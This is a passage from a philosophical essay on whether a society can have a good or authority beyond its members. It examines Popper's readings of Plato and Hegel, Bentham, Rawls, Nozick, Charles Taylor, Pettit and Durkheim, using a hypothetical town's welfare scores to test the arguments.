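The argument also affects fewer organicists than one might expect. Hegel's organism is a structure of three powers, and Spencer, who said that constitutions grow, distrusted planners even more than Popper did. The argument applies better to Plato. Socrates says that the founders of his city should wipe the canvas clean before painting, and suggests sending everyone over ten into the countryside so that the founders can bring up the children differently. Founders who changed so much at once would have great trouble finding out which of their ideas were mistaken.

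Popper accepts that societies have structures we can study, so he accepts a modest form of the claim that a society is a distinct whole. His view that we should explain those structures through the actions of individuals is a separate doctrine. His argument about wholes also does not establish whom reform should benefit, since a government could move cautiously, one measure at a time, towards making its citizens serve the state.

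### Justice as the interest of the state

Popper's most openly moral argument is about the collectivist's standard of justice. He finds that standard in the fourth book of the *Republic*, where Socrates says that a carpenter and a shoemaker could exchange jobs without doing the city much harm. But the city would be ruined, Socrates says, if a craftsman forced his way into the warrior class, or an unworthy warrior into the class of guardians. Since doing the greatest wrong to one's own city is injustice, he concludes that justice is each class doing its own work.

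Popper notices that Socrates keeps asking whether something harms the city, and concludes that for Plato "the criterion of morality is the interest of the state". On this view, whatever strengthens the state is right, so a strong state can do no wrong to its citizens or its neighbours. A man hit in the street would suffer no injustice himself, because only the state could suffer one.

This goes further than the passage does. Someone who says that ruining one's city is unjust may think many other things are unjust too. Socrates later describes justice in a person as the proper order of the parts of the soul, and he checks this account by asking whether such a person would steal gold left in his care or betray his friends. The city's interest matters greatly to Socrates, but it is not obviously his only standard.

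Vlastos took the city's good to be the good of all its citizens and denied that Plato would sacrifice them to anything beyond themselves. C. C. W. Taylor's defence in "Plato's Totalitarianism" (1986) conceded more to Plato's critics. Taylor distinguished states that use people for the state's own ends from states that claim complete control over people for those people's good. He put Plato's city in the second group, which makes it paternalist as well as totalitarian. This reading fits the *Republic* well, since the guardians aim to improve the citizens' lives but give them hardly any say in what a better life is.

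Popper's first reviewers were harsher. Klosko (1996), in *Popper's Plato*, reports that the classicist G. C. Field accused Popper of squinting round the corner to catch a glimpse of Hitler. Klosko still thinks Popper established that Plato was a totalitarian "in some sense". The rulers of Plato's city control education, the arts and all the weapons, and believe they know for certain what is good. Klosko cites Renford Bambrough's definition of totalitarianism as the doctrine that moral and political questions have a single, accessible and infallible source of answers. Plato's city meets this definition much more clearly than it deserves Popper's charge, which is about whose interests the rulers serve rather than what they can know.

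Klosko rejects Popper's explanation of why Plato wanted such a city. Popper says Plato believed in a law of history by which all states decay, and hoped to stop the decay by preventing change. But in the *Laws* Plato describes a monarchy that improved over time. Popper also treats Plato's Forms, the perfect patterns that things in this world imperfectly copy, as something like the ancestors of those things, which Klosko calls plainly false.

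Popper later softened his charge against Plato. In the first edition of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he wrote of the "identity" of Plato's theory of justice with modern totalitarianism, but by the fourth edition he had changed this to "similarity". He also came to accept that Plato sincerely wanted to make people happy. This led him to change his view of totalitarianism, whose appeal he now attributed partly to its attempt to meet a real need. *Popper vs Plato* (Vorontsov, 2025) still uses the terms of his original contrast, comparing the liberal and totalitarian conceptions of justice in Popper's book.

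Whatever Plato thought, Rocco and Neesse held views very similar to the one Popper attacks. If the interest of the state is the only standard, a prisoner whose torture strengthens the state has no grounds for complaint. Most readers will reject the standard for that reason. Rocco might accept the consequence, though, and Popper has no premise that would force him to give up the standard.

Popper thinks we should ask what we want from a state, rather than what a state really is. His rival standard is that a state should protect everyone's freedom as equally as possible. He illustrates this with a hooligan who claims the right to move his fist wherever he likes, and a judge who replies that his neighbour's nose sets the limit. Aristotle objected to theories of this kind because he thought a state should also make its citizens good. Popper answers that officials who controlled people's moral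 lives would destroy personal responsibility. Bosanquet made a similar point about force and good motives. Popper admits that his standard is a political demand, so he does not claim to have proved normative individualism.

### How Popper quoted Hegel

Popper is much ruder about Hegel than about Plato. He calls Hegel the "missing link" between Plato and modern totalitarianism, and says many totalitarians know how much they owe him. In *The Hegel Myth and Its Method*, Kaufmann (1959) examines Popper's evidence and finds most of it worthless.

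Kaufmann objects above all to what he calls quilt quotations. Popper takes sentences from different places, joins them with dots, and prints them inside one pair of quotation marks. To show how this method can mislead, Kaufmann stitches together sayings of Jesus about swords and fire until they sound like a speech in favour of war and arson. Popper's first quotation of this kind has eight pieces, all from students' notes of Hegel's lectures. Popper gives the references at the back of the book, but advises readers to finish each chapter before turning to its notes.

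Popper's reading of Hegel on equality illustrates the problem. He quotes Hegel as saying that only people who are already equal in property, age and so on can deserve equal treatment before the law, and concludes that Hegel has twisted equality into its opposite. But he leaves out the end of the sentence, where Hegel lists the matters he has in mind, such as taxes, military service and punishment. Kaufmann explains that Hegel wants people of equal wealth to pay equal taxes and does not want the same punishment for unequal crimes, a view few egalitarians would reject.

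The famous line about the state as the march of God also comes from lecture notes. Kaufmann translates it as saying that God's way with the world is that there should be a state. This is milder, though it still attributes the state to God.

Popper claims that Hegel's one aim was to please his employer, the King of Prussia. But Hegel published a passage on war in 1807, when he admired Napoleon, who had crushed the Prussian army the year before. Kaufmann points out that Hegel's later view of war was more moderate. The *Philosophy of Right* also calls for trial by jury and a parliament that meets in public, neither of which Prussia had. Kaufmann denies that Hegel judged states only by their success. Hegel says that a law can fit a country's circumstances and institutions perfectly and still be illegitimate and irrational.

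Kaufmann is right that Popper had no basis for saying that Hegel thought war good in itself, since Hegel says only that war is not an absolute evil and has an ethical element. But Kaufmann is too kind to Hegel when he suggests that Hegel was just looking back at wars that had advanced civilisation. Hegel makes a general claim, in the text he published himself, that war keeps peoples ethically healthy.

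### Whether Hegel was a source of fascism

The National Socialists' opinions of Hegel mostly count against Popper. Kaufmann reports that Rosenberg denounced Hegel twice in *The Myth of the Twentieth Century*, which had reached 878,000 copies by 1940, and gave an admiring chapter to Schopenhauer, whom Popper thought far superior to Hegel. Hans F. K. Günther, the party's leading authority on race, wrote a book about Plato. The lawyer Carl Schmitt, who joined the party in 1933, wrote that year that one could say Hegel had died on the day Hitler became chancellor. He meant that the party had ended the kind of state Hegel had described, one run by professional officials.

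Popper's claim that Nazi racism came from Hegel is the weakest in his book. Hegel wrote with hostility about Jews in some early essays that he did not publish, but in the *Philosophy of Right* he says that a human being counts as a human being, "not because he is a Jew, Catholic, Protestant, German, Italian", and defends civil rights for Jews. J. F. Fries, a philosopher whom Popper preferred to Hegel, published a pamphlet in 1816 that called for the extermination of what he termed the Jewish caste. Popper also says that replacing Hegel's "spirit" with "blood" makes little difference to the doctrine, but a doctrine based on blood excludes people because of their ancestry, even if they share the country's language, laws and loyalties.

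Kaufmann says that National Socialist writers rarely cited Hegel and usually disapproved of him. This is truer of the party's ideologists than of its law professors, some of whom were Hegelians. Karl Larenz, who taught at Kiel, drew on Hegel's idea of an ethical community in his work on a new German law. But in 1935 he contradicted Hegel on the point that mattered most to the victims, by proposing to replace the rule that every human being has legal capacity with one that made only people of German blood full members of the legal community.

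Popper's case is stronger for Italy, where Gentile had spent years reworking Hegel's philosophy before he became a fascist. His claim that citizen and state share one will developed out of that work. But Gentile also complained that Hegel had limited the state by treating family and civil society as distinct from it and by ranking art, religion and philosophy above it. He wanted a state without those limits. Rocco reached much the same politics from a biological idea of the nation.

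Hegel was a source for one important version of Italian fascism, though its author removed much of what protected the citizen in Hegel's theory. National Socialist racial doctrine did not come from him, and there is little reason to think that either movement depended on him to develop.

Influence is in any case a poor test of what a philosopher meant. As Kaufmann points out, the Nazi publisher Julius Streicher constantly quoted the Gospel of John. German schools used selections of Plato's most authoritarian passages, and Rosenberg praised Plato for trying to save his people on a racial basis. If Nazi approval counted as evidence, it would count against Plato far more than against Hegel. But Popper's best evidence about Plato is in the dialogues themselves, so his case against Plato does not depend on who admired them later.

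### If Popper misread them both

If Popper was wrong about nearly everything he said of Plato and Hegel, we would have to give up his story of a single tradition running from Plato through Hegel to modern totalitarianism, along with most of his accusations about the two men's motives. His arguments against holism would be much less affected. People in modern societies would still compete for one another's places, and Dickens would still be an example of an unselfish individualist. A welfare officer would still create new relations that somebody else would have to control. The objection to treating the state's interest as the standard of justice would no longer apply to Plato, but it would still apply to Rocco.

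If Taylor is right that Plato was a paternalist, then Plato did not rank the state above its citizens, and Popper needs a different objection to him. Popper's claim that only democracy allows people to reform their institutions without violence provides one. Plato's guardians may be sincere and still be wrong about what is good for a potter. The potter cannot criticise them in public or vote them out, so the guardians would go on making the same mistake, as would the founders who emptied the city of adults. Popper can make this objection without showing that Plato was wicked or that his city had interests of its own.

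However, this argument applies only to rulers whom nobody can correct. A democratic majority can also decide to sacrifice an innocent person, and may discover its mistake too late to help him. To rule that out, Popper has to rely on his demand that the state protect everyone's freedom equally.

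## Whether a society can gain when none of its members do

Rocco thought a nation had ends that could conflict with those of its living members, and Popper objected to making the interest of the state the standard of justice. Neither settled whether a state has any interest apart from the people in it. Many liberals deny that it does, arguing that once we have counted what happens to every member of a society, there is no further gain or loss. If they are right, the claim of priority in value fails, because a society without a good of its own has nothing that could rank above the good of its members.

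### Bentham's fictitious body

The English reformer Jeremy Bentham helped found utilitarianism, the view that we should judge acts and laws by how much happiness they produce. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he calls the community a "fictitious body" made up of the individuals we think of as its members. According to a note in a modern edition, "member" could mean any organ of a body, so Bentham is mocking the old comparison of a community to a body. He defines the community's interest as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". He had the book printed in 1780 and published it nine years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*.

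Bentham distinguished towns from imaginary things such as unicorns. He thought "town", like many useful nouns, names nothing by itself, and that we understand such nouns by restating the whole sentences that contain them. For example, "The fire was bad for the town" means roughly that it was bad for people who live there.

One can agree with Bentham that a community has no interest beyond its members' interests without agreeing that we should add those interests up. A father may think his family's good consists entirely in how his children fare, and still refuse to make one child miserable so that the other four can each be a little happier.

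Bentham asserts his view more than he argues for it. An organicist who thinks a nation is as real as a person will simply deny that it is fictitious.

### Hobhouse on the family and the million

Hobhouse concedes more to the holists, accepting that a group can be a distinct whole. A heavy object may not move at all when two men push it one after the other, but it moves when they push together. Even so, he says, the result is just the sum of their efforts as they work together. Whether a whole is more than the sum of its parts therefore depends on whether we mean the parts as they are in the association or as they would be outside it.

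He then applies this to welfare. A family changes its members deeply, and they would live differently if they scattered. But any happiness or misfortune of the family is the happiness or misfortune of one or more of its members. This is persuasive, because if a neighbour told us that every one of the Smiths was ill and miserable but that the family was flourishing, we would think he was joking or meant their bank balance.

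Organicists can appeal to the common belief that people should put society before themselves. Hobhouse shares this belief, and says that the interests of a million people are greater than the interests of one. But the comparison is between one member and all the others, so it gives no reason to sacrifice everyone who belongs "or may belong" to a society for the society's sake. Someone who loves his neighbours as himself should be willing to give way to a million of them, but he has no reason to want the whole million to suffer.

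Hobhouse admits that such a sacrifice would be arguable if a society were something other than the individuals in it. He has therefore shown that ordinary duties to other people are no evidence that a society has an interest beyond those of its members, but not that no such interest exists. Organicists still have to find evidence for it elsewhere.

He makes an exception for groups that exist to promote something beyond themselves. A band of conspirators might rightly judge it better for them all to die than for their revolution to fail. He quotes a French motto to the effect that one's own name may be disgraced so long as France is free. The gain from the conspirators' deaths goes to other French people, not to the conspiracy.

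A nationalist might claim this exception by saying that his nation also has a mission, perhaps to spread a religion or to civilise its neighbours. If the mission really helped people elsewhere, it could justify some sacrifice, as rescuing sailors justifies the risks a lifeboat crew takes. But the nation would then be a means to other people's good, and the nationalist could no longer call it an end in itself. Besides, conspirators and lifeboat crews usually volunteer, whereas most people are born into their nation.

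### A flood and a plan for greatness

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, ten live alone on farms by the river. Each person's welfare score is 10 in ordinary times. One winter the river threatens the streets where the other 990 live. If the council does nothing, each of those 990 will fall to 4. If it opens a sluice and floods the farms, each farmer will fall to 2 and everyone else will stay at 10.

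The council opens the sluice. A few years later, when the farmers have recovered, it adopts a plan to make the town great. It taxes everyone to build a triumphal arch and a garrison that frightens the surrounding towns. Everybody's score falls to 9, even counting any pride they take in the arch and any safety they get from the garrison. The plan doesn't benefit outsiders or later generations either.

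| What the council does | Each of the 990 | Each of the ten farmers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the river flood the streets | 4 | 10 | 4,060 |
| Floods the farms | 10 | 2 | 9,920 |
| Leaves the town as it is | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Adopts the plan for greatness | 9 | 9 | 9,000 |

Flooding the farms raises the total by 5,860. The council can defend this by pointing to the 990 people saved, without appealing to a separate good of the town. The council may still have treated the farmers unfairly, but that dispute is between the farmers and the people saved.

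The council cannot defend the plan for greatness in this way, because it does not benefit anyone. If the town has a good of its own, the effect of a policy on the overall good would be:

change in overall good = change in the members' total + change in the town's own good

For the plan, this comes to −1,000 plus whatever the town itself gains. The plan has some merit only if the town gains something, and it is worthwhile only if the town gains more than 1,000. A town could have a good of its own that was too small to justify the plan, so proving that such a good exists would not prove that it takes priority.

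Bentham would say that a society gains nothing beyond what its members gain, but one can reject a plan that leaves every member worse off without adding up happiness as he did. Adding requires a common unit for different people's happiness, which may not exist. When every member is worse off, we can tell that the members have lost without comparing one person's loss with another's.

### Rawls on treating many people as one

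The American philosopher John Rawls also denied that a society has a higher life of its own, but he thought utilitarians made a mistake similar to the organicists'. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he observes that a sensible person will accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Utilitarians extend this rule to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and tries to satisfy as many as he can, so he weighs one person's loss against another's gain as if both happened to the same person. Rawls objects that this fails to take seriously "the distinction between persons", because the people who bear the loss, such as the farmers, are not the people who enjoy the gain.

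So Bentham, who thought the community was a fiction, adds up its members' interests as though they belonged to one person. His theory gives the council no reason to adopt the plan for greatness, but it would allow the council to ruin ten farmers whenever others gain more than the farmers lose.

Rawls sets the organic view aside without refuting it, in a separate passage explaining why he begins with individuals. He does not want to rely on an undefined idea of community, or to suppose that society is an organic whole whose life is "distinct from and superior to that of all its members". His stated reason is mainly clarity, and he promises to explain the value of community later from his own starting point.

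His method for choosing principles of justice leads to the same result. He asks what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be a farmer or a shopkeeper could well accept a rule that lets the council flood farms in an emergency, as long as it compensates the farmers. If money could make up for the farmers' losses, the other 990 people would each have to give up only about 0.08 of a point. Nobody would accept the plan for greatness, because it would leave them worse off whoever they turned out to be.

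An organicist can fairly object that only individuals take part in Rawls's negotiation. If the town had interests of its own, nobody would be there to defend them. The procedure therefore shows what follows from normative individualism, and someone who doubts normative individualism will doubt the procedure too.

### Nozick and the dentist

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), makes the point about separate persons more bluntly and draws a more radical conclusion.

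1. People often accept a cost for their own greater good, as when they go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later.
2. A society cannot do this, because there is no "social entity with a good" that bears the cost and enjoys the benefit. There are only different people with their own lives.
3. So when we use one person to benefit others, he loses and they gain, and nothing else happens.
4. So nobody may be sacrificed for others.

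The third step is a useful reply to officials who use phrases like "the good of the town" to avoid saying who benefits. The council ought to tell the farmers that it is flooding their land for the sake of the people in the streets, who can then thank the farmers and compensate them.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Like Spencer's argument from feeling, the first three rule out sacrificing the farmers for the town's own sake, but not for the sake of the other 990 people. To protect the farmers, Nozick needs the further principle that we may not make someone bear a loss for other people without his consent. He bases this principle on Kant's view that people are ends and not merely means, and treats it as a "side constraint", a limit on what we may do, rather than a goal to promote. Someone whose goal was to minimise the number of people used as means might use one person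 to prevent five others from being used, but a side constraint forbids this.

That is a serious moral view, but the absence of a social entity does little to support it. Even if the town had a good of its own, Nozick could forbid the council to use farmers to promote it, just as he forbids one person to use another.

Nozick's own text also suggests that separate lives do not rule out every imposed sacrifice. He leaves open whether we may break a side constraint to avert a moral catastrophe, and the drowning of 990 people might be one. He also imagines that you are at the bottom of a well and someone throws an innocent man down at you, whose body will crush you unless you destroy it with a ray gun. Nozick calls such cases incredibly difficult, but he says that his ban on aggression does not forbid force against an innocent threat such as this man, who would get nothing in return for his death.

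Rawls and Nozick both stressed that persons are separate, but they disagreed about taxes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, both thought that the state exists to provide conditions in which individuals can define the good life for themselves. But Rawls wanted inequalities to work to the advantage of the worst off. He thought that nobody deserves the talents they are born with, and proposed to treat the distribution of talents as a common asset. *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba, 2010) summarises Michael Sandel's objection that Rawls can do this only by violating his own principle that persons are distinct. Rawls can answer that talented people keep their talents, and that he is asking them to profit on terms the others could accept. Either way, we cannot work out how much each person owes the rest from the fact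 that people lead separate lives.

### Friendship, defence and a shared language

In his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that Bentham's account is incomplete because some goods cannot be broken down into separate goods for individuals.

He does not mean what economists call public goods, such as national defence. We buy defence together because it is cheaper, but each of us benefits from it separately. Robert Moore, in *Charles Taylor's Langue Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving*, points out that a household could in theory raise its own army, whereas friendship requires someone else even in theory. Part of what friends value is that they both know they are friends and both care about it.

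Taylor's larger examples are language and culture. A remark has meaning only because it belongs to an existing language. In a passage Keba quotes, Taylor distinguishes this from an ordinary practical need. Stone Age villagers could not have built the pyramids without more workers, but we can imagine a way to overcome that shortage. We cannot imagine making a pun in French if there were no French. Taylor concludes that if only certain cultures make a valuable experience possible, we should foster those cultures "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves". Rothfork reproduces this conclusion in his notes for students, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*.

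The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects that a good must be good for someone, and that groups have no interests besides those of their members. Keba replies that this objection does not apply to Taylor, who says only that we cannot understand some of the things that are good for people by studying each person alone. Taylor never says that a good can be for a group instead of for people.

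Keba raises a different objection, that culture itself depends on facts no culture made. People could not think of death as a merciful release, for example, if nobody died. If we must value whatever makes human choices possible, it seems arbitrary to value culture but not mortality. Taylor could answer that a community can lose its language through neglect but cannot lose death, so only the language calls for a policy. That explains why a government might pay attention to a language, but it does not show that the language is good apart from what people do with it.

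Even if Taylor is completely right, he has not described a good that a society could enjoy while all its members lost. A friendship that made both friends miserable would not be a success in some other sense. Nor would a language be a success if speaking it left everyone worse off, even counting jokes, songs and the pleasure of being understood.

Shared goods may, however, explain why people believe that a society can gain when all its members lose. Suppose that anyone in the town who gives up the local language for a national one gains 2 points from better jobs, but each of the other 999 people loses a hundredth of a point because they have one fewer person to talk to. Each person does better by switching, whatever the others do. If all of them switch, each gains 2 points and loses 9.99, ending up 7.99 worse off. A rule that kept the language in use would seem to make every person 2 points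 worse off, since each would gain that much by being the only one to switch. All 1,000 people could make this complaint, yet the rule would leave each of them better off than if everyone had switched.

### People who are not yet born

Rocco relied on the fact that a society outlasts its present members, but its future members are people too. Suppose the plan for greatness had been a plan to drain a marsh, which would leave each of the 1,000 present residents a point worse off and each of 3,000 later residents 2 points better off. The total would rise by 5,000. This resembles the flood, except that the people who gain live at a different time from the people who lose. Hobhouse allowed for such cases by including everyone who "may belong" to a society.

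The English philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a large project changes where people work and whom they marry, and so which children are born. After a century or so, perhaps nobody in the drained town would have existed if the council had left the marsh alone. In that case the later residents have good lives, but the plan has not made them better off. Without it, different people with somewhat worse lives would have lived there. The present residents lose and no later resident gains in the usual sense, yet many people would say that the council did well.

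This is an exception to the idea that nothing can be better unless it is better for somebody. A liberal who relied on that idea would have to give it up or say that the council had no reason to drain the marsh for these later residents. But the exception does not support the belief that the town has a separate good, because the reason for draining the marsh is still that people will live well there. The arch and the garrison do not lead to better lives for anyone, whoever is born.

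### The state as an end in itself

The title of the philosopher H. J. McCloskey's 1963 article, "The State as an Organism, as a Person, and as an End in Itself", names three ideas that people easily confuse. Someone can think that a state is an end in itself without thinking that it resembles an animal or has a mind. He may value it for what it is and not just for what it does for anyone, as others value a cathedral or a wild valley.

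This reply avoids Spencer's argument from consciousness, since nobody thinks a cathedral must feel pleasure to be worth having. The philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds, one beautiful and one ugly, that no conscious being would ever see. He thought it better that the beautiful one exist. If he is right, a magnificent town might have some value even if its magnificence benefits nobody.

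McTaggart (1908) disagreed with Moore. He held that only conscious beings and their states have value, though he admitted that this was a judgement he could not prove. He added that a state of mind can have value without the person knowing it. An organicist might therefore say that the plan for greatness ennobles the townspeople even though they feel only the taxes. Mure raises a similar possibility when he asks whether citizens gain "a higher value and significance" by serving the state. But if they do, their lives are better in a way the scores left out, and the plan is no longer a case where nobody gains.

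Some liberals accept a value of Moore's kind without noticing. They think equality is good in itself, but equality is a feature of a whole society, not of any one member. If a storm reduced everyone in an unequal town to the same low level, they would have to say that it improved the town in one respect, although it helped no one. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection because he expected most people to find the conclusion hard to believe. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, accepts the conclusion.

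If Moore is right, a change can make a society more valuable while making all its members worse off. But the society itself doesn't benefit, just as a painting doesn't benefit when a restorer cleans it, even though it becomes more beautiful. If greatness is valuable only in the way that beauty is, the council cannot say that the town needs greatness or would suffer without it, and those claims made a sacrifice sound like something owed to the town. The council can say only that the result is splendid enough to justify making 1,000 people worse off.

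It is also hard to see why states should have this value more than other things do. A forest, for example, is often more beautiful than a garrison. *Man in Community*, one of the Gifford Lectures, accepts the claim of dependence but denies that the whole has any meaning except as far as it is realised in its members.

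## How much of holism a liberal can accept

Many liberals agree with organicists about what a society is and disagree only about what it may require of its members. Charles Taylor thought that liberals and their critics often argued past each other because they did not separate these two questions. His 1989 essay "Cross-Purposes" distinguishes ontological questions, about what we must mention to explain social life, from questions of advocacy, about what we should favour.

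### Taylor's four positions

On the ontological question, atomists think we can understand people's capacities and goods without mentioning their society, which holists deny. On the question of advocacy, individualists put personal rights and freedom first, while collectivists put the community's life or goals first. A person can consistently combine either answer to the first question with either answer to the second.

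| | Individualist | Collectivist |
|---|---|---|
| **Atomist** | Nozick, who starts from individuals who already have their rights and asks what state they could accept | B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who wanted to design a culture that would condition people to behave in ways that helped it survive |
| **Holist** | Wilhelm von Humboldt, a German reformer who thought people develop through close ties with others, and wanted the state to do little except keep them safe | Rocco, for whom society is a series of generations and individuals are its means |

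Nozick, Skinner and Humboldt are Taylor's own examples, but he puts Marx where the table has Rocco. Marx is a doubtful case, because the *Communist Manifesto* looks forward to a society in which the free development of each person is the condition for the free development of all.

Taylor's "holism" covers both the claim that individuals depend on society and the claim that society is a distinct whole, and his "collectivism" covers both the community's value and its authority over its members. His scheme therefore has no separate place for someone who thinks a Gaelic-speaking village matters more than its families' convenience but denies that the council may stop those families from leaving.

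Taylor thinks the two questions are related, because what people are like limits what we can sensibly favour. He argues that a free country survives only if citizens care about its institutions as something they share. His example is the Watergate scandal, which outraged many Americans who had lost nothing themselves. If he is right, a liberal who wants a state that appeals only to private advantage may want something that cannot last. According to *Challenging Taylor's Ontology of Common Sense*, most interpreters trace Taylor's own defence of community to his ontology. But his argument about Watergate gives liberals a reason to encourage public spirit for the sake of freedom, not a reason to rank the community above its members.

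Philip Pettit also uses two axes, but both are about what people are. One is whether social forces override people's own reasons for acting, as those he calls collectivists believe. The other is whether a person could think at all without relations to other people. In *The Common Mind*, Pettit defends a "holistic individualism", the view that human thought needs communal resources but people keep their autonomy.

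His argument for the holist half is about following rules. To think of something as a game, a person must be able to apply the idea wrongly. Someone who relied only on how things struck him at the moment could not tell a mistake from a change of mind. People can tell them apart because they treat disagreement, with others or with their own earlier judgements, as a sign that somebody has gone wrong, and look for the cause. A forgetful hermit could perhaps do some of this with a diary, so the argument may show only that ordinary human thinking depends on other people. Either way, people can depend on others to correct their thinking and still make their own choices.

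Pettit's holism also affects which freedoms he values. A man alone on an island suffers no interference, but he lacks the standing of someone whom others cannot push around at will. Pettit came to think that political freedom consists in this standing, which exists only among other people. He therefore replaces a value that a solitary person could enjoy with a social one, but it is still a value for individuals.

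### What we owe a society that makes us free

Taylor's earlier essay "Atomism" (1979) tries to derive an obligation from the claim of dependence. *Does Basing Rights on Autonomy Imply Obligations of Political Allegiance?* (2010) identifies the essay's target as theories like Nozick's, which treat rights as independent of any duty to belong to a society, support it or obey its laws. Taylor argues roughly as follows.

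1. We give rights to people and not to stones because people have capacities that deserve respect. For many of the rights liberals care about, the relevant capacity is that of choosing one's own way of life.
2. If this capacity deserves respect, we ought to help people develop it as well as leave them alone to use it.
3. Most people can develop it only in a certain kind of society.
4. So anyone who claims these rights has an obligation to belong to such a society and support it.

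A libertarian could try to avoid the argument by basing rights on the capacity to feel pain, which people have without much help from society. But that would support too few rights, because it would allow a kindly master to choose people's religion and work for them as long as he kept them comfortable.

The third step is persuasive, because a girl who has never heard of anyone choosing an occupation is unlikely to think of choosing hers. Taylor includes universities, newspapers and law courts among the institutions that sustain the idea of choice, and even mentions the sewage plants and power grids that the others depend on. A family might teach a child to choose without all of these, but it would draw on habits that its neighbours and ancestors had developed.

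The second step is more open to dispute. If rights are side constraints, as Nozick thinks, I can respect my neighbour's ability to compose music by leaving her scores alone, without owing her piano lessons. Taylor can reply that it would be odd to think choice too precious to interfere with, yet not mind if the next generation grew up incapable of it. This is a good reply, but it supports a general duty that people share, like the duty to relieve famine. It does not establish how much each person owes, or whether officials may collect it by force. To justify a tax, Taylor also needs a principle of fairness, such as the one that makes it reasonable to charge a shirker for a sewer.

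The obligation is also to support a kind of society, which need not be one's own. A nurse who moves from Norway to Canada still supports a society in which people can choose how to live. Someone who smuggles banned newspapers into a dictatorship does more for the capacity to choose than a neighbour who obeys the censor. Taylor's argument therefore gives people a reason to resist some governments as well as to support others.

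Taylor's argument could still justify heavy demands, such as conscription against an invader who would abolish freedom of choice. But the conscript would be fighting for the ability of other people, including those not yet born, to lead their own lives. This would therefore not be priority in authority, which lets a state sacrifice its members for ends of its own. A government that relied on Taylor's argument would have to show that its war protected somebody's freedom, and could not justify the war by national prestige alone.

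Suppose that a free society could avoid collapse only by imprisoning an innocent journalist. Her imprisonment would serve other people's freedom rather than a separate good of the state, so the obligation to support the society might seem to favour it. Taylor can answer that his argument began with respect for a capacity the journalist also has. This gives her a strong claim, but his argument provides no way to weigh it against everyone else's.

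### Whether explanations must end with individuals

Taylor and Pettit ask what people need in order to think and choose. The dispute over methodological individualism, which was liveliest from the 1940s to the 1960s, is about how to explain social events.

Hayek argued that nobody observes an economy or a state in the way we observe a mountain. We observe people buying, selling and obeying orders, and we understand the whole by working out how these actions fit together. The British philosopher J. W. N. Watkins developed this into a requirement for explanations. In 1957 he called the claim that full employment caused inflation a "half-way" explanation. A "rock-bottom" explanation would describe the beliefs, circumstances and choices of the people involved, such as employers who offered higher wages because they could not find workers.

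The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum argued in "Societal Facts" (1955) that we cannot explain some of what individuals believe without referring to institutions. He imagined explaining to a visitor from the Trobriand Islands what happens when a customer hands a bank teller a slip of paper and receives money. We could describe what each person does and believes, but the teller believes that the paper is a withdrawal slip, and we cannot explain that belief without mentioning banks. If we try to explain banks by describing more people, we find that these people's beliefs are about banks too.

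Steven Lukes turned this into a dilemma in "Methodological Individualism Reconsidered" (1968). Some facts about individuals, such as the state of their brains, can be stated without referring to society, but nobody has managed to explain an election with those alone. Others, such as that they vote or cash cheques, presuppose institutions. If methodological individualists allow only the first kind, their programme looks hopeless. If they also allow the second, they exclude hardly anything that a holist wanted to mention.

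Lukes's dilemma shows that society cannot be explained solely by facts about individuals that do not already presuppose society. Watkins's advice to explain social events through individuals' actions mostly holds, since an economist who links employment to inflation should still want to know why people raised their prices.

We can discuss what individuals deserve without settling the dispute between Watkins and Mandelbaum over social explanation. Suppose a bank fails because a rumour that it is in trouble leads its customers to rush to withdraw their savings. Watkins would explain the failure by each customer's reasonable wish to withdraw before the others. Mandelbaum would add that we cannot describe the customers' fears without referring to the institution of banking. Both explanations could be correct, and we still would not know whether taxpayers should compensate a customer who arrived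 too late.

Hayek thought the two issues were more closely connected. He accepted that methodological and political collectivism are logically distinct, but thought that political collectivism would lose its intellectual basis without methodological collectivism. In his view, people who believe that society has aims of its own, which one mind could grasp, will expect somebody to direct it. This may be true of some planners. But Mandelbaum's argument attributes no aims to banks, so someone can accept it without wanting anybody to direct society.

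### Hobson and Durkheim

J. A. Hobson (1858–1940), an English economist and journalist, kept the comparison of society to an organism and used it to argue for rights and welfare. He went further than his friend Hobhouse and was willing to credit society with something like a mind and will of its own. In *The Crisis of Liberalism* (1909) he reasoned that a body cannot be healthy if its cells are starving, so a healthy society must ensure that its members have what they need to live and develop. He also compared votes and protests to the messages a brain depends on from the organs, since through them the government learns where something is wrong.

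This is a clever answer to Huxley, who had said that the brain rules the body with a rod of iron, because a brain that stopped responding to the nerves would soon let the hand burn. Hobson also argued that because people produce wealth together, society creates part of its value and may tax that part to pay for common needs.

If members have rights because the whole needs healthy parts, they could lose those rights when they stop being useful, as they could under Rocco. Hobson did not draw that conclusion, but he wrote in *The Social Problem* (1901) that it was dangerous for a government to leave the production of children to unrestricted private enterprise. Someone who thinks of children mainly as future cells of society can easily come to ask whether society needs them. Hobson could reply that a society is healthy only if all its members live well. That would protect everyone, but it is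 a value judgment he could not learn from bodies, which can be healthy while some of their cells die.

Durkheim also defended individual rights, but without comparing the nation to a body. In 1894 a French military court convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of a treason he had not committed. In March 1898 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière defended the army and mocked the professors and writers who doubted the verdict. He thought they were spreading individualism, "the great sickness of the present time". Durkheim replied a few months later. Lukes (1969), in *Durkheim's 'Individualism and the Intellectuals'*, introduces a translation of the reply and admires how it uses Brunetière's own argument against him.

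Durkheim agrees that social life would be impossible if nothing ranked above private interests. But he distinguishes the egoism he attributes, not quite fairly, to Spencer from the individualism of Kant and Rousseau, which honours the human person in everyone. He argues that France needs this second kind of individualism.

1. A society holds together only if its members share beliefs that have authority over them.
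2. As a society grows and people's work becomes more specialised, they have less and less in common. In the end they share little except their humanity.
3. So respect for the human person is the only belief left that can unite them. Durkheim calls it a religion in which man is "both believer and God".
4. A religion that tolerates sacrilege loses its hold on people.
5. So people who defend one man against injustice are also defending society.

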